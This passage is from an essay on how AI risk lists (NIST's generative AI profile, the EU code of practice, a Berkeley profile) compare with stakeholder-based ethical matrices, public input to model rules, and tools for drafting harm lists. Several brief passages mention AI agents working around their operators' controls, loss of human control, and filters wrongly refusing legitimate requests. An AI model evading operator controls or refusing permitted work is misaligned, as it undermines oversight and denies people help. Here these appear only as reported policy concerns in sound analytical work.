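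A defender of NIST can fairly reply that the profile is a companion to the framework, whose activities still apply. A hospital that deploys a chatbot can use both, describing its patients under Map and then checking the twelve risks for anything it has missed. The developer of the model behind the chatbot is in a worse position. It can list types of users, but it can't describe settings that other companies haven't created yet. NIST acknowledges the difficulty, noting that some known risks are hard to estimate "given the wide range of GAI stakeholders, uses, inputs, and outputs". ("GAI" is its abbreviation for generative AI.)

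### Harmful bias at two councils

Suppose a model gets 3 per cent of questions about housing benefit wrong in English and 13 per cent wrong in Bengali. (The numbers are made up.) The harmful bias entry covers this gap because it mentions uneven performance between languages. The developer could measure the gap before any council bought the model.

The entry gives the auditor a column, but to rate a cell in it, they must also know who asks the questions, what those people do with the answers, how much a wrong answer harms them, and what help they would have had without the model.

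NIST notes in a footnote that the idea of harm presumes a baseline against which the AI makes things worse, and that people may disagree about the right baseline when the problem is a disparity between groups. Its examples are of people who end up worse off than they would be with no AI system.

Two hypothetical councils each receive 1,000 questions a year from Bengali speakers. Council A has replaced a Bengali-speaking adviser who got 4 per cent of her answers wrong. Council B had no service in Bengali, so residents asked relatives, who were wrong 30 per cent of the time.

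| Bengali speakers at | Wrong answers a year before | Wrong answers a year now | Excess over 1,000 questions in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council A | 40 | 130 | 100 |
| Council B | 300 | 130 | 100 |

At council A, 90 more answers a year are wrong. If a wrong answer can cost a family its rent money, ORCAA's auditors would probably colour the cell red. At council B, 170 fewer answers are wrong, so Bengali speakers as a group are better off than they would be without AI. But the model still serves them worse than it serves English speakers. An auditor with a separate column for fairness might colour that cell yellow at both councils, or red if the law requires councils to serve the two groups equally well.

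The developer's measurement is the same in every case, and it is compatible with nearly any colour.

The table also needs more rows. Council A's adviser has lost her job, and a landlord may go unpaid because his tenant wrongly believes she can't claim. The entry on harmful bias would not lead an auditor to either of them.

### Shorter lists for developers

The European Union has a shorter list with more legal force. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. The code specifies four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people.

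Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties under the Act are mandatory. In a statement on the website *AI Act Documents*, the experts who chaired the drafting explain that these duties apply to providers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to providers of such models and not to AI systems, so a letting agent who builds a screening tool on such a model has no duties under the chapter. The Act has separate rules for deployers, including the assessments under Article 27.

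Developers who sign the code must name each systemic risk and estimate its likelihood and severity, using benchmarks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they must send the results to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

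A developer can attempt such a rating without a list of parties because the four risks threaten almost everyone. It still has to imagine how somebody might misuse the model, but it doesn't need to identify which groups a nerve agent would harm. However, the four risks leave out most of what worries an auditor like O'Neil. A model that wrongly rejects thousands of tenants creates none of them, unless "manipulation" is defined very broadly.

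Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) try to cover both kinds of harm in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a University of California, Berkeley profile that adapts NIST's framework mainly for developers of large general-purpose models. They keep the Map step, asking each developer to identify "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses" and the possible impacts on individuals, groups (including populations vulnerable to disproportionate harm) and society. The developer then checks for six factors that could make the harm severe, such as correlated bias, an ability to deceive people, and loss of control.

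The three lists compare as follows:

| | NIST's profile | EU code, safety chapter | Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Organisations that develop or deploy generative AI | Providers of the most advanced models | Mainly developers of large models |
| Main list | Twelve risks | Four systemic risks | Six factors that make harm severe |
| Affected people | One action on identifying them | Mostly anybody | Individuals, groups and society |
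| Legal force | None | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | None |

Barrett and colleagues also sensibly recommend that an organisation take on the risk assessments for which it has enough information and ability, or substantially more of them than others in the supply chain. By that rule, the developer measures the error rate in Bengali and the council finds out who relies on the answers. But the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" still leaves open how widely to look for uses. A developer could foresee landlords using the model to screen tenants, but would be unlikely to predict a particular charity's plan to close its helpline.

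### What a developer can do before release

Taxonomies are most useful when an ethical matrix is still almost empty. A developer that finds the 13 per cent error rate can reduce it before release without knowing that council A exists, and every later product that answers questions in Bengali benefits.

Fixed categories also let people compare models. Two audits of single uses can't be compared this way, since one might cover early-career hiring and the other eating disorders. In December 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that includes a taxonomy it developed with Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has built this taxonomy into a public leaderboard of models. A council that can't afford an audit could at least consult the leaderboard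 before choosing a model.

A list of harms also protects against some oversights. The categories in a taxonomy, like the columns for Mepham's three principles, are there even if nobody has interviewed the people they matter to. Students named stereotyping as a top concern after using Microsoft's form, which suggests that such prompts work.

The argument is strongest for harms that could fall on anybody. If a model helped somebody to start an epidemic, a table of stakeholders would need a row for everyone, which is hardly worth drawing up. Researchers can instead measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. They need volunteers and a realistic task, but no list of victims. When NIST wrote its profile in 2024, studies had found that language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offered.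 Those models are now long out of date, so the rating needs redoing, but the category still makes sense. In November 2026 the agency asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

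A list can also include harms that an audit of one use would miss. NIST describes "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model for decisions such as hiring and lending, so its failures affect all of them at once. Barrett and colleagues include correlated bias among their six factors, which covers the case of the landlord, the employer and the lender who all used one model. Listing this harm gives somebody a reason to check which applicants are losing out everywhere, although it doesn't identify them.

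### Equal averages and refused requests

A single score for each harm doesn't show who bears it. If one in ten questions about housing benefit is in Bengali, the model with error rates of 13 per cent in Bengali and 3 per cent in the other language gets 4 per cent wrong overall (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13). A second model that gets 4 per cent wrong in both languages would have the same overall score, but the first is more than three times as likely to give a wrong answer to someone asking in Bengali.

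Developers can respond by reporting results by group, and NIST recommends measuring performance across demographic groups and subgroups. This works well if they already know which groups to compare. But someone has to think of Bengali speakers, and then of elderly Bengali speakers who use a regional dialect. Developers can choose a reasonable set of groups without listing everybody, but they are then listing stakeholders again. People also dispute whether a category could ever replace a person with a say in the matter.

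Lists of harms also handle trade-offs badly, because most entries describe what a model might do wrong and few describe what people lose when it refuses to help. NIST recommends content filters to block sexual and violent material. A strict filter protects people from fake images of themselves, but it may also stop a nurse from writing a leaflet about contraception. NIST's list has no entry for wrongly refused requests. The closest entry, on human-AI configuration, covers experts who distrust AI and so miss its benefits. NIST's general framework discusses trade-offs between characteristics of the system, such as privacy and safety, but these don't show who gains and who loses.

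Newer lists partly fix this problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Artificial Analysis index tests both harmful and legitimate requests, so that developers can see whether stronger safeguards make a model less useful. The results would show a rise in refusals, but anyone judging whether that rise was worthwhile would still need to know whether the refused requests came mainly from nurses or from people with no great need for an answer.

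### Categories from the past

NIST left out risks that it considered speculative in 2024, so none of its twelve entries clearly covers an AI agent that works around its operator's controls. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have since issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction and undermine the rules their operators set.

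Lists don't always come too late. Loss of control was already in the Berkeley profile in January 2025 and in the EU's code that July. NIST kept guesswork out of its profile by waiting for evidence, but this delayed the category. The Berkeley profile also had gaps, and left AI agents for a future version. Comparing all three lists would have worked better than relying on any one of them.

To help developers notice new harms, NIST also recommends consulting outsiders about emerging risks and watching for systems that people have started using in a new field. These methods are useful, but the developer still has to find out who uses its model and what happens to them.

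### The order to revise NIST's framework

Governments can remove categories as well as add them. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A notice saying so now appears above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

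The order concerns the general framework, and the notice doesn't mention the Generative AI Profile. But the profile follows the framework's subcategories, so NIST may well change both. Information integrity would then need a new definition, since the current one includes misinformation campaigns. NIST could also easily remove the profile's estimate of the carbon emitted in training a model. Changes to the treatment of harmful bias are harder to predict. The framework has a heading on "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", which plainly falls under the order, but its subcategory on fairness and bias uses none of those words, so NIST could leave it unchanged.

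The profile's one action on identifying affected people is more vulnerable to cuts than most. It is tagged with environmental impacts and harmful bias, the risks closest to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST cut back the entries on those two risks, the profile could lose its only instruction to find out whom generative AI affects, while the entries on weapons and hacking, which don't identify any affected people, stayed unchanged.

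NIST had not finished these changes as of August 2026, when it still described the revised framework as "in progress". In June, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the July 2024 profile, along with a plan from April for a new profile on critical infrastructure. An organisation that looks up the profile therefore finds the original twelve risks, more than a year after the White House ordered the revision.

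## Rows for roles or for the public at large

A developer that starts from NIST's list of harms still has to find out who would suffer them. It could instead keep the ethical matrix and use rows for roles general enough to cover every use. For example, whoever turns the model into a tool for screening tenants would fit a row for deployers, and the applicants it rejects would fit a row for people a system helped to judge, even if the developer had never thought about landlords. The developer could then write down every row before releasing the model.

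Supporters of this idea can add that the matrix originally had general rows, so part of the difficulty may come from how auditors later adapted it.

### Mepham's broad groups

In *The role of food ethics in food policy*, Mepham (2000) calls his four rows "broad interest groups". He admits that choosing them is partly subjective and that the list may be too restrictive, since it leaves out economic effects on society as a whole. For bST, a hormone used to increase milk production, he thinks the consumer row covers those effects indirectly, because almost everybody in Western countries consumes milk.

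Mepham also didn't need to find anybody from each row. He wanted a committee of "competent moral judges", a phrase he takes from Rawls, to work through the table. These judges need ordinary intelligence, some knowledge of the world, an awareness of their own bias, the ability to imagine other people's predicaments, and nothing to gain from the result. Such a committee can think about consumers in general. But ORCAA's auditors interview representatives and take the columns from their answers, so they need groups specific enough to have representatives. To that extent, the adaptation did create the problem.

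But Mepham filled these rows with evidence about a single hormone, bST, and even then he could say little about wildlife, because the effects depended on what farmers did next. They might keep fewer cows and free some land for nature, or move the cows indoors and plough up the pasture for a single crop. Mepham concludes that bST could either respect or infringe the principles for wildlife. With a general-purpose model, most rows of the table depend in the same way on what people do with the model.

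A broad row can also hide opposite effects. Mepham cites official American predictions that in 1999 bST would earn farmers who adopted it an extra $3 per cow and cost farmers who didn't $84 per cow. If each group owned half the cows, the average would be a loss of $40.50 per cow, which is wrong for both groups.

People who work with broad rows often end up dividing them. *Facilitating ethical reflection among scientists using the ethical matrix* (Jensen, Forsberg and colleagues, 2011) reports on workshops for scientists who study disease in farm animals. The scientists started with a table of six rows, but a group discussing hardier hens split the producers' row into breeding companies and egg producers, and the consumers' row into consumers in rich countries and consumers worldwide. The group thought European shoppers might dislike a push for more productive hens, while people elsewhere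 might gain from cheaper protein.

Agreeing on a row didn't settle what to put in it, either. Four of the group's six members gave top priority to the hens on farms. But some of the four were thinking of the better lives hardier hens could have, while others were thinking of owners who might put them in worse housing.

There is still a good argument for fixing some rows in advance. In *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, Schroeder and Palmer (2003) object to giving people an empty table, because those filling it in may leave out a stakeholder, deliberately or not. Their example is the Norwegian fisheries workshop, which they say left out the fish. The table that Mepham and colleagues print from that workshop does mention the pain of fish, but under "the biosphere". Schroeder and Palmer would always include animals, the environment and future generations, since none of these can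 speak for themselves.

A tenant who doesn't know that a model scored her can't speak for herself in practice, though she could in principle. A permanent row for people whom a system evaluates without their knowledge would therefore fit the spirit of the proposal.

### The same roles in every use

The philosopher Clinton Castro proposes rows of this sort in "The Bi-Level Ethical Matrix and Near-Term AI" (2025), with one each for developers, deployers, data subjects (the people whose data a system uses), decision subjects (the people it helps to judge) and society. Castro restricts the proposal to near-term systems, but these include the general-purpose models already in use, so the problem of open-ended uses remains.

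Roles are attractive because they stay the same when the people change. If a landlord's software rejects a tenant and a school's software grades a pupil's essay, the tenant and the pupil are both decision subjects, though they have little else in common.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) describe people by whether they decide about a risk, benefit from it or are exposed to it. A person can have any combination of these roles. The property firm decides to use a screening tool and benefits from it. The tenant is exposed to the tool's mistakes but has no part in the decision. Somebody who asks a chatbot about her own rash has all three roles, since she chooses to ask, may get useful advice and suffers if it is wrong.

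Douglas and colleagues define an ethical risk as any risk associated with an AI system that may cause its stakeholders to fail in their responsibilities to each other. They worry most about people exposed to a risk that others decide about. These people depend on the decision-makers and are at risk of domination, a term from political theory for being subject to someone else's decisions without having a say in them.

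This definition covers wrongs that do no harm. A reckless driver who hits nobody has still done something wrong. Similarly, a landlord may wrong a tenant by rejecting her because of a score she can't see or challenge, even if she finds a better flat the next day. An auditor can identify this wrong from the relationship between landlord and tenant without estimating how likely or severe the harm is, which is an advantage when nobody can yet rate a model's harms.

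The following table applies roles to a general-purpose assistant, with Castro's rows plus one for users, and Mepham's three principles as columns. I marked a cell "empty" if nobody can say anything useful about it without knowing what the assistant is used for, and "trivial" if the entry would suit almost any technology.

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, lawsuits, reputation | Freedom to decide what the model refuses | The same rules for competitors |
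| Deployers | Empty | Notice before the developer changes or withdraws the model | Equal access for rival firms |
| Users | Empty | Knowing that they are talking to a machine | Equal accuracy across languages |
| Data subjects | No leaks of personal details | A say in whether the developer trains on their data | Payment for writers and artists |
| Decision subjects | Empty | Trivial: a chance to object | Trivial: equal treatment of similar cases |
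| Society | No help for people building weapons | Trivial: informed public debate | Trivial: widely shared benefits |

Eleven of the eighteen cells contain something a developer could work on before release. The rows for the developer and the data subjects are full because these parties have a stake in the model itself. The row for decision subjects contains nothing specific, although these are the people auditors most wanted a matrix for when they examined hiring software.

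Even a trivial cell can give the developer a useful rule. The developer could say that any customer that uses the model to help judge people must tell those people and let them appeal to a human. This would cover tenants, pupils and benefit claimants without listing them. It would also help the tenant who would otherwise never learn that a model scored her. But the developer would have to enforce the rule, and a letting agent who improvises a screening tool on a general chatbot may never read it. The rule would also be excessive for a shop that uses the model to choose who gets a discount voucher, so the developer needs some idea of the stakes before deciding how strict to be.

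Some affected people also don't fit the roles. The tenants New York City's chatbot put at risk weren't necessarily users, and their landlords, not the chatbot, made the decisions about them. In a table of roles, these tenants fall under "society", along with the dinner guest whose allergy a meal planner didn't allow for. A row called "other affected people" would include both, but it wouldn't lead the auditor to look for either.

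### A thousand Americans write a constitution

The row for society raises the question of who should speak for society. Schroeder and Palmer think the matrix is excellent for finding facts but can't be used to weigh them. Like Mepham, they reject adding up good and bad cells. They also reject ranking the cells in a fixed order, because that would favour one moral theory over the others. Instead, they would have the stakeholders discuss the completed table and, if necessary, vote. The developer of a general-purpose model can't bring all its stakeholders together, but it can recruit a sample of the public.

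Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles such as choosing the most respectful response. In 2023, it worked with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project to ask the public to write one, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. According to Suresh and colleagues, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography, voted on candidate principles and could submit their own. Principles with high agreement went into the constitution, which Anthropic then used to train a model.

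Anthropic compared this model with one trained on a constitution written by its own staff. It reported that the two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. These results suggest that public input needn't make a model worse, but they don't show that the model treats affected people better in practice, since the bias test consists of questions about groups that the test's designers chose.

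The experiment also had a small effect on Claude. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the model's constitution and credited this research. So a sample of the public can draw a developer's attention to a particular group, even when nobody recruited the participants to represent it.

Random sampling, unlike a list of stakeholders, doesn't require the developer to know whom to look for. Tenants, patients and parents will all be in the sample, roughly in proportion to their numbers. This works well when a rule affects most people in a similar way, such as a rule on how a chatbot should discuss elections, but badly for small groups. If one adult in 1,000 belongs to a group, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If one in 100 does, the sample will include about ten members, who can propose a principle but can't get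 it adopted if most of the others disagree.

Requiring broad agreement makes this harder. Anthropic's participants were divided over proposals that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should put individual liberty and personal responsibility ahead of collective welfare, so both stayed out of the constitution. Leaving out divisive principles is a reasonable way to write rules that most people can accept. But a protection for a minority may be divisive because only that minority needs it, and a vote doesn't measure how much each voter has at stake.

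The sample also included only Americans, while people use Claude in many countries. A worldwide sample would correct this, though it would make each national minority an even smaller share of the sample.

Suresh and colleagues describe several related methods, tried in projects that OpenAI funded under its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. Some projects recruited representative samples, and others recruited smaller groups defined by place or background. Participants voted, talked in online chat rooms or gave interviews, and in some projects a language model ran the discussion or summarised the answers. The researchers often gave no explicit guidance on how a developer should use the results.

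In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who had compared possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI said that their preferences mostly agreed with its rules for its models, and that it had changed some rules where they differed. Anthropic involved the public less in its next major constitution, published in January 2026, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

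### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues doubt that better surveys would solve the problem. They argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model intended for almost every purpose.

To support this, they review what developers have tried, using a framework by Delgado and colleagues that covers why people take part, what they can change, who they are and how they contribute. Participation ranges from consultation, in which the developer collects people's preferences, through inclusion and collaboration to ownership, in which participants shape the whole design.

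The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowd-workers or contractors compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then uses its predictions to reward the first model for answers people would prefer. Suresh and colleagues classify this as consultation in every respect. The developer decides what counts as a good answer, and the workers can do little except compare answers. Most developers don't document who the workers are or how they were recruited.

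Having participants write rules for the model, as in Anthropic's experiment, does somewhat better. Suresh and colleagues classify its purpose and its choice of participants as inclusion, because it aims to make the model reflect people's values. But they consider the stakes low, because participants have no guarantee that their principles will change the model, and the training is too complicated for them to check. Participants also have no say in whether the company develops the model or what other data it uses.

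The review also covers red teaming, which Suresh and colleagues include because it is meant to give participants more agency. A red team of tenants could find failures that a developer's staff would not think to look for, so red teaming is more useful than a general survey for discovering missing rows. However, the developer normally chooses the team and can decide not to fix the failures.

I think the argument for a ceiling combines two separate obstacles. One is that companies keep control. Suresh and colleagues selected examples of what developers had done by 2024, which can't show what a more willing developer could do. A company could promise to adopt whatever a public panel decides, or let the panel block a release. Either would give the participants far more power without making the model less general.

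A panel with a binding vote would still lack information about how the model would be used. Suppose it had to decide whether an assistant should give advice on cutting calories. Its members wouldn't know how many of the people asking had an eating disorder, or whether a charity like NEDA would put the assistant on its website. Suresh and colleagues therefore want most participation to happen closer to the uses, including in the shared layer for fields such as healthcare.

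The panel could still decide well on matters that don't vary much with how the model is used. Its members could say how cautious an assistant should be when it can't tell who is asking, or how many unnecessary refusals they would accept to prevent one serious injury. Developers' staff already make such trade-offs, and it is hard to see why they should have more authority to do so than a sample of the public.

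### Scanlon's generic reasons

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers the best support for weighing the complaints of unidentified people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the objections people in different positions would have to it with the objections others would have to the alternatives.

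A principle may apply to millions of people, many of whom we cannot consult. Scanlon therefore relies on generic reasons, which people have because of their situation, described in general terms. People who need a home have reason to object to a principle that lets landlords reject applicants by computer without explanation, and landlords have reason to object to one that requires an hour's interview with every applicant. We can compare these objections without knowing any particular tenant or landlord.

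Scanlon also compares individuals' objections instead of adding them up, so a thousand landlords who each save ten minutes don't automatically outweigh one tenant who loses her home. This fits the matrix well, since nobody is supposed to add up its cells either.

Using generic reasons to defend general rows for AI models extends Scanlon's theory, since he was not writing about AI. Mepham built the matrix on other theories, and neither Suresh and colleagues nor Douglas and colleagues make this argument. This extension has at least two difficulties.

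First, a generic reason still depends on a situation. "Somebody who needs a home and has been rejected without explanation" covers millions of people, but it is much more specific than "decision subject". A decision subject might be waiting for a flat, an essay grade or a discount voucher, and would have a different complaint in each case. So under Scanlon's idea, the developer doesn't have to identify the people but still has to imagine the uses.

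The second is how to treat risk. Suppose an assistant's advice on rashes helps nearly everybody who asks but leads one parent in a million to overlook meningitis, and the child dies. Before anybody asks, each parent may have good reason to accept a rule that allows the advice, because the likely benefit outweighs the tiny risk. Afterwards, the parent whose child died has a far stronger complaint than anybody who, without the advice, would have had to wait for a doctor. Philosophers who broadly agree with Scanlon disagree about whether to judge the rule by each parent's prospects beforehand or by the complaints people have afterwards. If the auditor uses prospects, whether the rule is acceptable depends on probabilities that nobody knows before release.

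There is also the practical question of whether people can work out other people's reasons without asking them. Jensen and colleagues provide some evidence from four of their workshops, held between November 2007 and February 2008, where nearly all the participants were scientists from universities or the breeding industry. The participants discussed the suffering of research animals frankly, questioned the benefits of their own work and considered farmers in poor countries. Of the 44 who returned feedback forms, 42 said the matrix had helped.

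A fifth workshop, in January 2009, included people from farming and animal welfare organisations. One of its groups raised a concern about the integrity of animals that had not come up in the other four. But many of the scientists' groups had explicitly discussed developing countries, and this workshop didn't. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the outsiders made no substantial difference to the depth of the discussion, though they warn that their material is too limited for strong conclusions. Facilitators guided every workshop, and most of the first four included somebody trained in ethics, so the quality of the discussions can't be credited to the matrix alone.

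The scientists also had something specific to imagine, because each of the first four workshops opened with a particular piece of research, such as the work on hardier hens. The fifth opened without one, and a participant who had been to an earlier workshop wrote afterwards that the concrete example had worked better.

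## Building the list from model output and usage records

Language models can now write thousands of concrete examples like those that opened the farm-animal workshops, and a developer's usage records show what people have asked its model to do. On one view, then, listing stakeholders fails for general-purpose models only because people write the list by hand and before release. A language model could draft it instead, and the developer could correct it as people start using the product.

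In the matrix notation, the drafting tools produce guesses about which uses belong in U and which parties belong in S(u). Usage records replace some of the guesses about U with observations. They also measure p(u), each use's share of the total, which nobody knows before release.

### Generating rows for a known use

*AHA!* (short for "Anticipating Harms of AI"), by Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), describes software that fills in an ethical matrix like O'Neil and Gunn's. The user describes a system and how an organisation will use it, and chooses the columns, which are ways the system can go wrong, such as rejecting a good candidate. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then suggests stakeholders for the rows.

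For each cell, AHA! generates the opening of a short story. In the hiring example, the reader imagines being an applicant whom the system wrongly classified as unqualified, and says how this might harm them. Paid crowd workers and GPT-3 both complete the stories, and the researchers sort the answers into kinds of harm.

Buçinca and colleagues asked 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 for examples of harm that five systems could cause. The systems were for hiring, lending, diagnosing disease, moderating social media and checking employees' messages for toxic language. The researchers judged 7 per cent of the 4,113 examples not meaningful, and people had written more of these than GPT-3 had. Using both sources gave the widest range of harms. For the system that checks messages, the crowd workers came up with an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per stakeholder and GPT-3 with 14.1, but together they came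 up with 19.2.

The researchers also interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI. All nine found plausible harms in the output that they thought they would have missed. One admitted overlooking content moderators, and another said people easily forget the other applicants for a job.

The researchers themselves wrote the stakeholder list for the hiring system, gave it to GPT-3 as an example, and edited the lists the model produced for the other four systems. They didn't measure how many affected groups were still missing, so these results are little help in judging whether the rows were complete.

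All five systems also had a stated use, which a pilot experiment suggests is important. When the researchers didn't specify what would happen after the system made a prediction, both the crowd workers and GPT-3 described ways somebody might misuse the system instead of harms to the stakeholder. The researchers solved this by adding details, for example that the system would notify the employee's manager. A tenants' association consulted about a model with no set use would have the same difficulty.

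### Guessing the uses as well

Other tools generate the uses too. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is designed for people who build an application by writing instructions, or a prompt, for a language model. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays a warning if many of them are similar. A language model then summarises the prompt and suggests uses, followed by stakeholders for each use and harms to each stakeholder. The results form a tree that the user can edit.

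For a prompt that detects toxic text, Farsight sometimes suggested that personnel departments would use it to screen job applicants. Most participants hadn't expected this. Some then realized that a company could run the tool on applicants' social media posts, which adds people who would never appear in a list of the tool's users.

Ten Google employees helped with the design and 42 took part in the evaluation. Participants first listed harms from an email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids on the toxicity detector, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used each aid:

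| Aid | Average change in number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight without the editable tree | +3.00 |
| Written guide based on existing methods | −0.14 |

People who had used either version of Farsight thought of more harms afterwards, but raters did not find these harms significantly more likely or more severe. Farsight's largest effect was on whether people considered indirect stakeholders, such as somebody mentioned in a text. It is free and open-source, so a letting agent who would never pay for an audit could use it while building a screening tool.

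In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) started with only the name of a technology, asking GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition and analysis. Each answer had to specify a sector, a purpose, a capability, a user and an "AI subject", meaning the person directly affected. If a school takes attendance with facial recognition, for example, the school is the user and the students are the subjects. The researchers then used a second prompt to sort the uses into the risk categories of the EU's AI Act.

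GPT-4 produced 138 uses and marked eight of them as unrealistic. The researchers compared the list with 75 uses they had found in 97 academic articles. Counting loose matches, the list covered all but three, or 96 per cent. One of the three it missed was a pair of smart glasses that display the names and social media activity of people the wearer sees. Those people could be passers-by who don't know that anyone is identifying them.

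Twelve developers and 13 compliance experts then assessed the uses. Most of them considered the remaining 130 realistic. The compliance experts' majority view matched 94.5 per cent of the risk labels, but they had seen each label and its reasoning before judging, and they agreed only moderately with each other.

O'Neil's approach requires an auditor to choose which uses to examine first, and labels like these could help. They didn't narrow the choice much here, because GPT-4 classified 76 of the 138 uses as high-risk or prohibited. But facial recognition is an unusually sensitive technology, so the labels might separate the uses of a general assistant better.

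The length of the list probably reflects the prompt more than the number of uses that exist. The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of 46 sectors, and it returned 138 uses, exactly three per sector. They say that without the sectors it would have returned mostly the best-known uses. They also call comprehensive coverage "practically unattainable", even for this one technology, because each use can involve so many different people and places. Listing a single "AI subject" also leaves out anyone affected indirectly, such as a parent the school phones because the camera failed to recognise her child.

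### Brainstorming in teams and surveying the public

AHA!, Farsight and ExploreGen help one person at a time, but teams often carry out impact assessments. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used workshops with 28 people to develop AI aids for teams, then tested the aids in ten workshops with 54 people. The teams discussed either a chatbot companion or a system that allocates kidneys for transplant.

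Teams assessing the chatbot produced better work with AI assistance, judged by criteria such as how plausible and unusual the impacts were. The improvement was limited for the kidney system, and Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be less useful for tasks that need deep expertise. The better result for the more general product is encouraging for assessing general-purpose models. But a chatbot companion is still a particular use that most people can easily imagine, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can list the stakeholders of a model with no set use.

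Participants used the aids less while coming up with ideas than later, when organising those ideas and choosing remedies. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer only hints early on, and only when a team is stuck. This would preserve the team's own thinking but produce fewer machine-generated rows.

Members of the public can also contribute to lists. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) showed 40 Americans stories written by GPT-4 about harm from generative AI in the news media. Participants named people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. Merging similar answers left 228 pairs of stakeholder and action, such as schools teaching pupils to judge what they read. "Stakeholder" here means somebody who should act, not somebody harmed, so these answers can't be used directly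 as the rows of an ethical matrix.

A list can lose information as researchers tidy it. For example, Barnett and colleagues combined journalists and editors into "news publishers", although the two groups might have different concerns about AI.

They also show that the most common answers aren't always the most important. Only one person had suggested that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms, but when another 86 participants rated the pairs, this became one of the highest priorities for preventing loss of control. Barnett and colleagues emphasise that the samples weren't representative, but a developer who ranks uses only by how often they occur could easily overlook important ones in the same way.

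### Plausible harms and actual harms

Most studies of generated lists evaluate whether the items seem sensible or whether people find them useful. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* trains language models on harms reported in the news and assesses their output for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility, but a harm can score well on all four without ever occurring.

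Expert ratings don't solve this. In the Farsight study, seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom also wrote the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of 989 harms. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Because the raters agreed so little, the finding that Farsight made no difference to likelihood or severity is weak evidence in either direction.

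A better test would be to generate a list, leave it unchanged for two years, and then compare it with the people AI had harmed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with companies' published statements about risk, using the same labels for the people harmed in both. Researchers could label generated lists in the same way.

Anyone comparing the lists would have to account for their length. Suppose incidents harm 20 groups over the two years. A list of 50 groups includes 12 of them (60 per cent), and a list of 1,000 includes 19 (95 per cent). But 24 per cent of the groups on the shorter list suffered harm, compared with 1.9 per cent on the longer one, so a developer with time to investigate only 50 groups would do better with the shorter list.

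The test must also use incidents more recent than the model's training data, or the model may repeat what it was trained on. News reports miss many harms, and a developer may prevent a harm because it was on the list, which would make a useful warning look like a false alarm. Even so, the test would be a better measure of a list's accuracy than another survey of whether practitioners liked it.

Somebody also has to read the output. Specialists told Buçinca and colleagues that AHA! might replace the problem of thinking up harms with that of reviewing them, and a developer in the ExploreGen study felt overwhelmed by the 138 uses. AHA! produced about 820 examples per system, which would take nearly 14 hours to read at one minute each. Reading that many for each of 5,000 uses would take about 38 working years. That is far less time than auditing each use separately would take, but it doesn't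 include speaking to anyone affected.

### How Clio groups conversations

Usage records would at least show which of the imagined uses occur. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system for studying how people use its chatbot, Claude. The system finds patterns in millions of conversations without employees having to read them all.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio, sets out how the system works:

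1. A language model reads each conversation and records a feature of it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out personal details.
2. Clio groups similar requests into clusters, each with a summary.
3. It deletes clusters that contain too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
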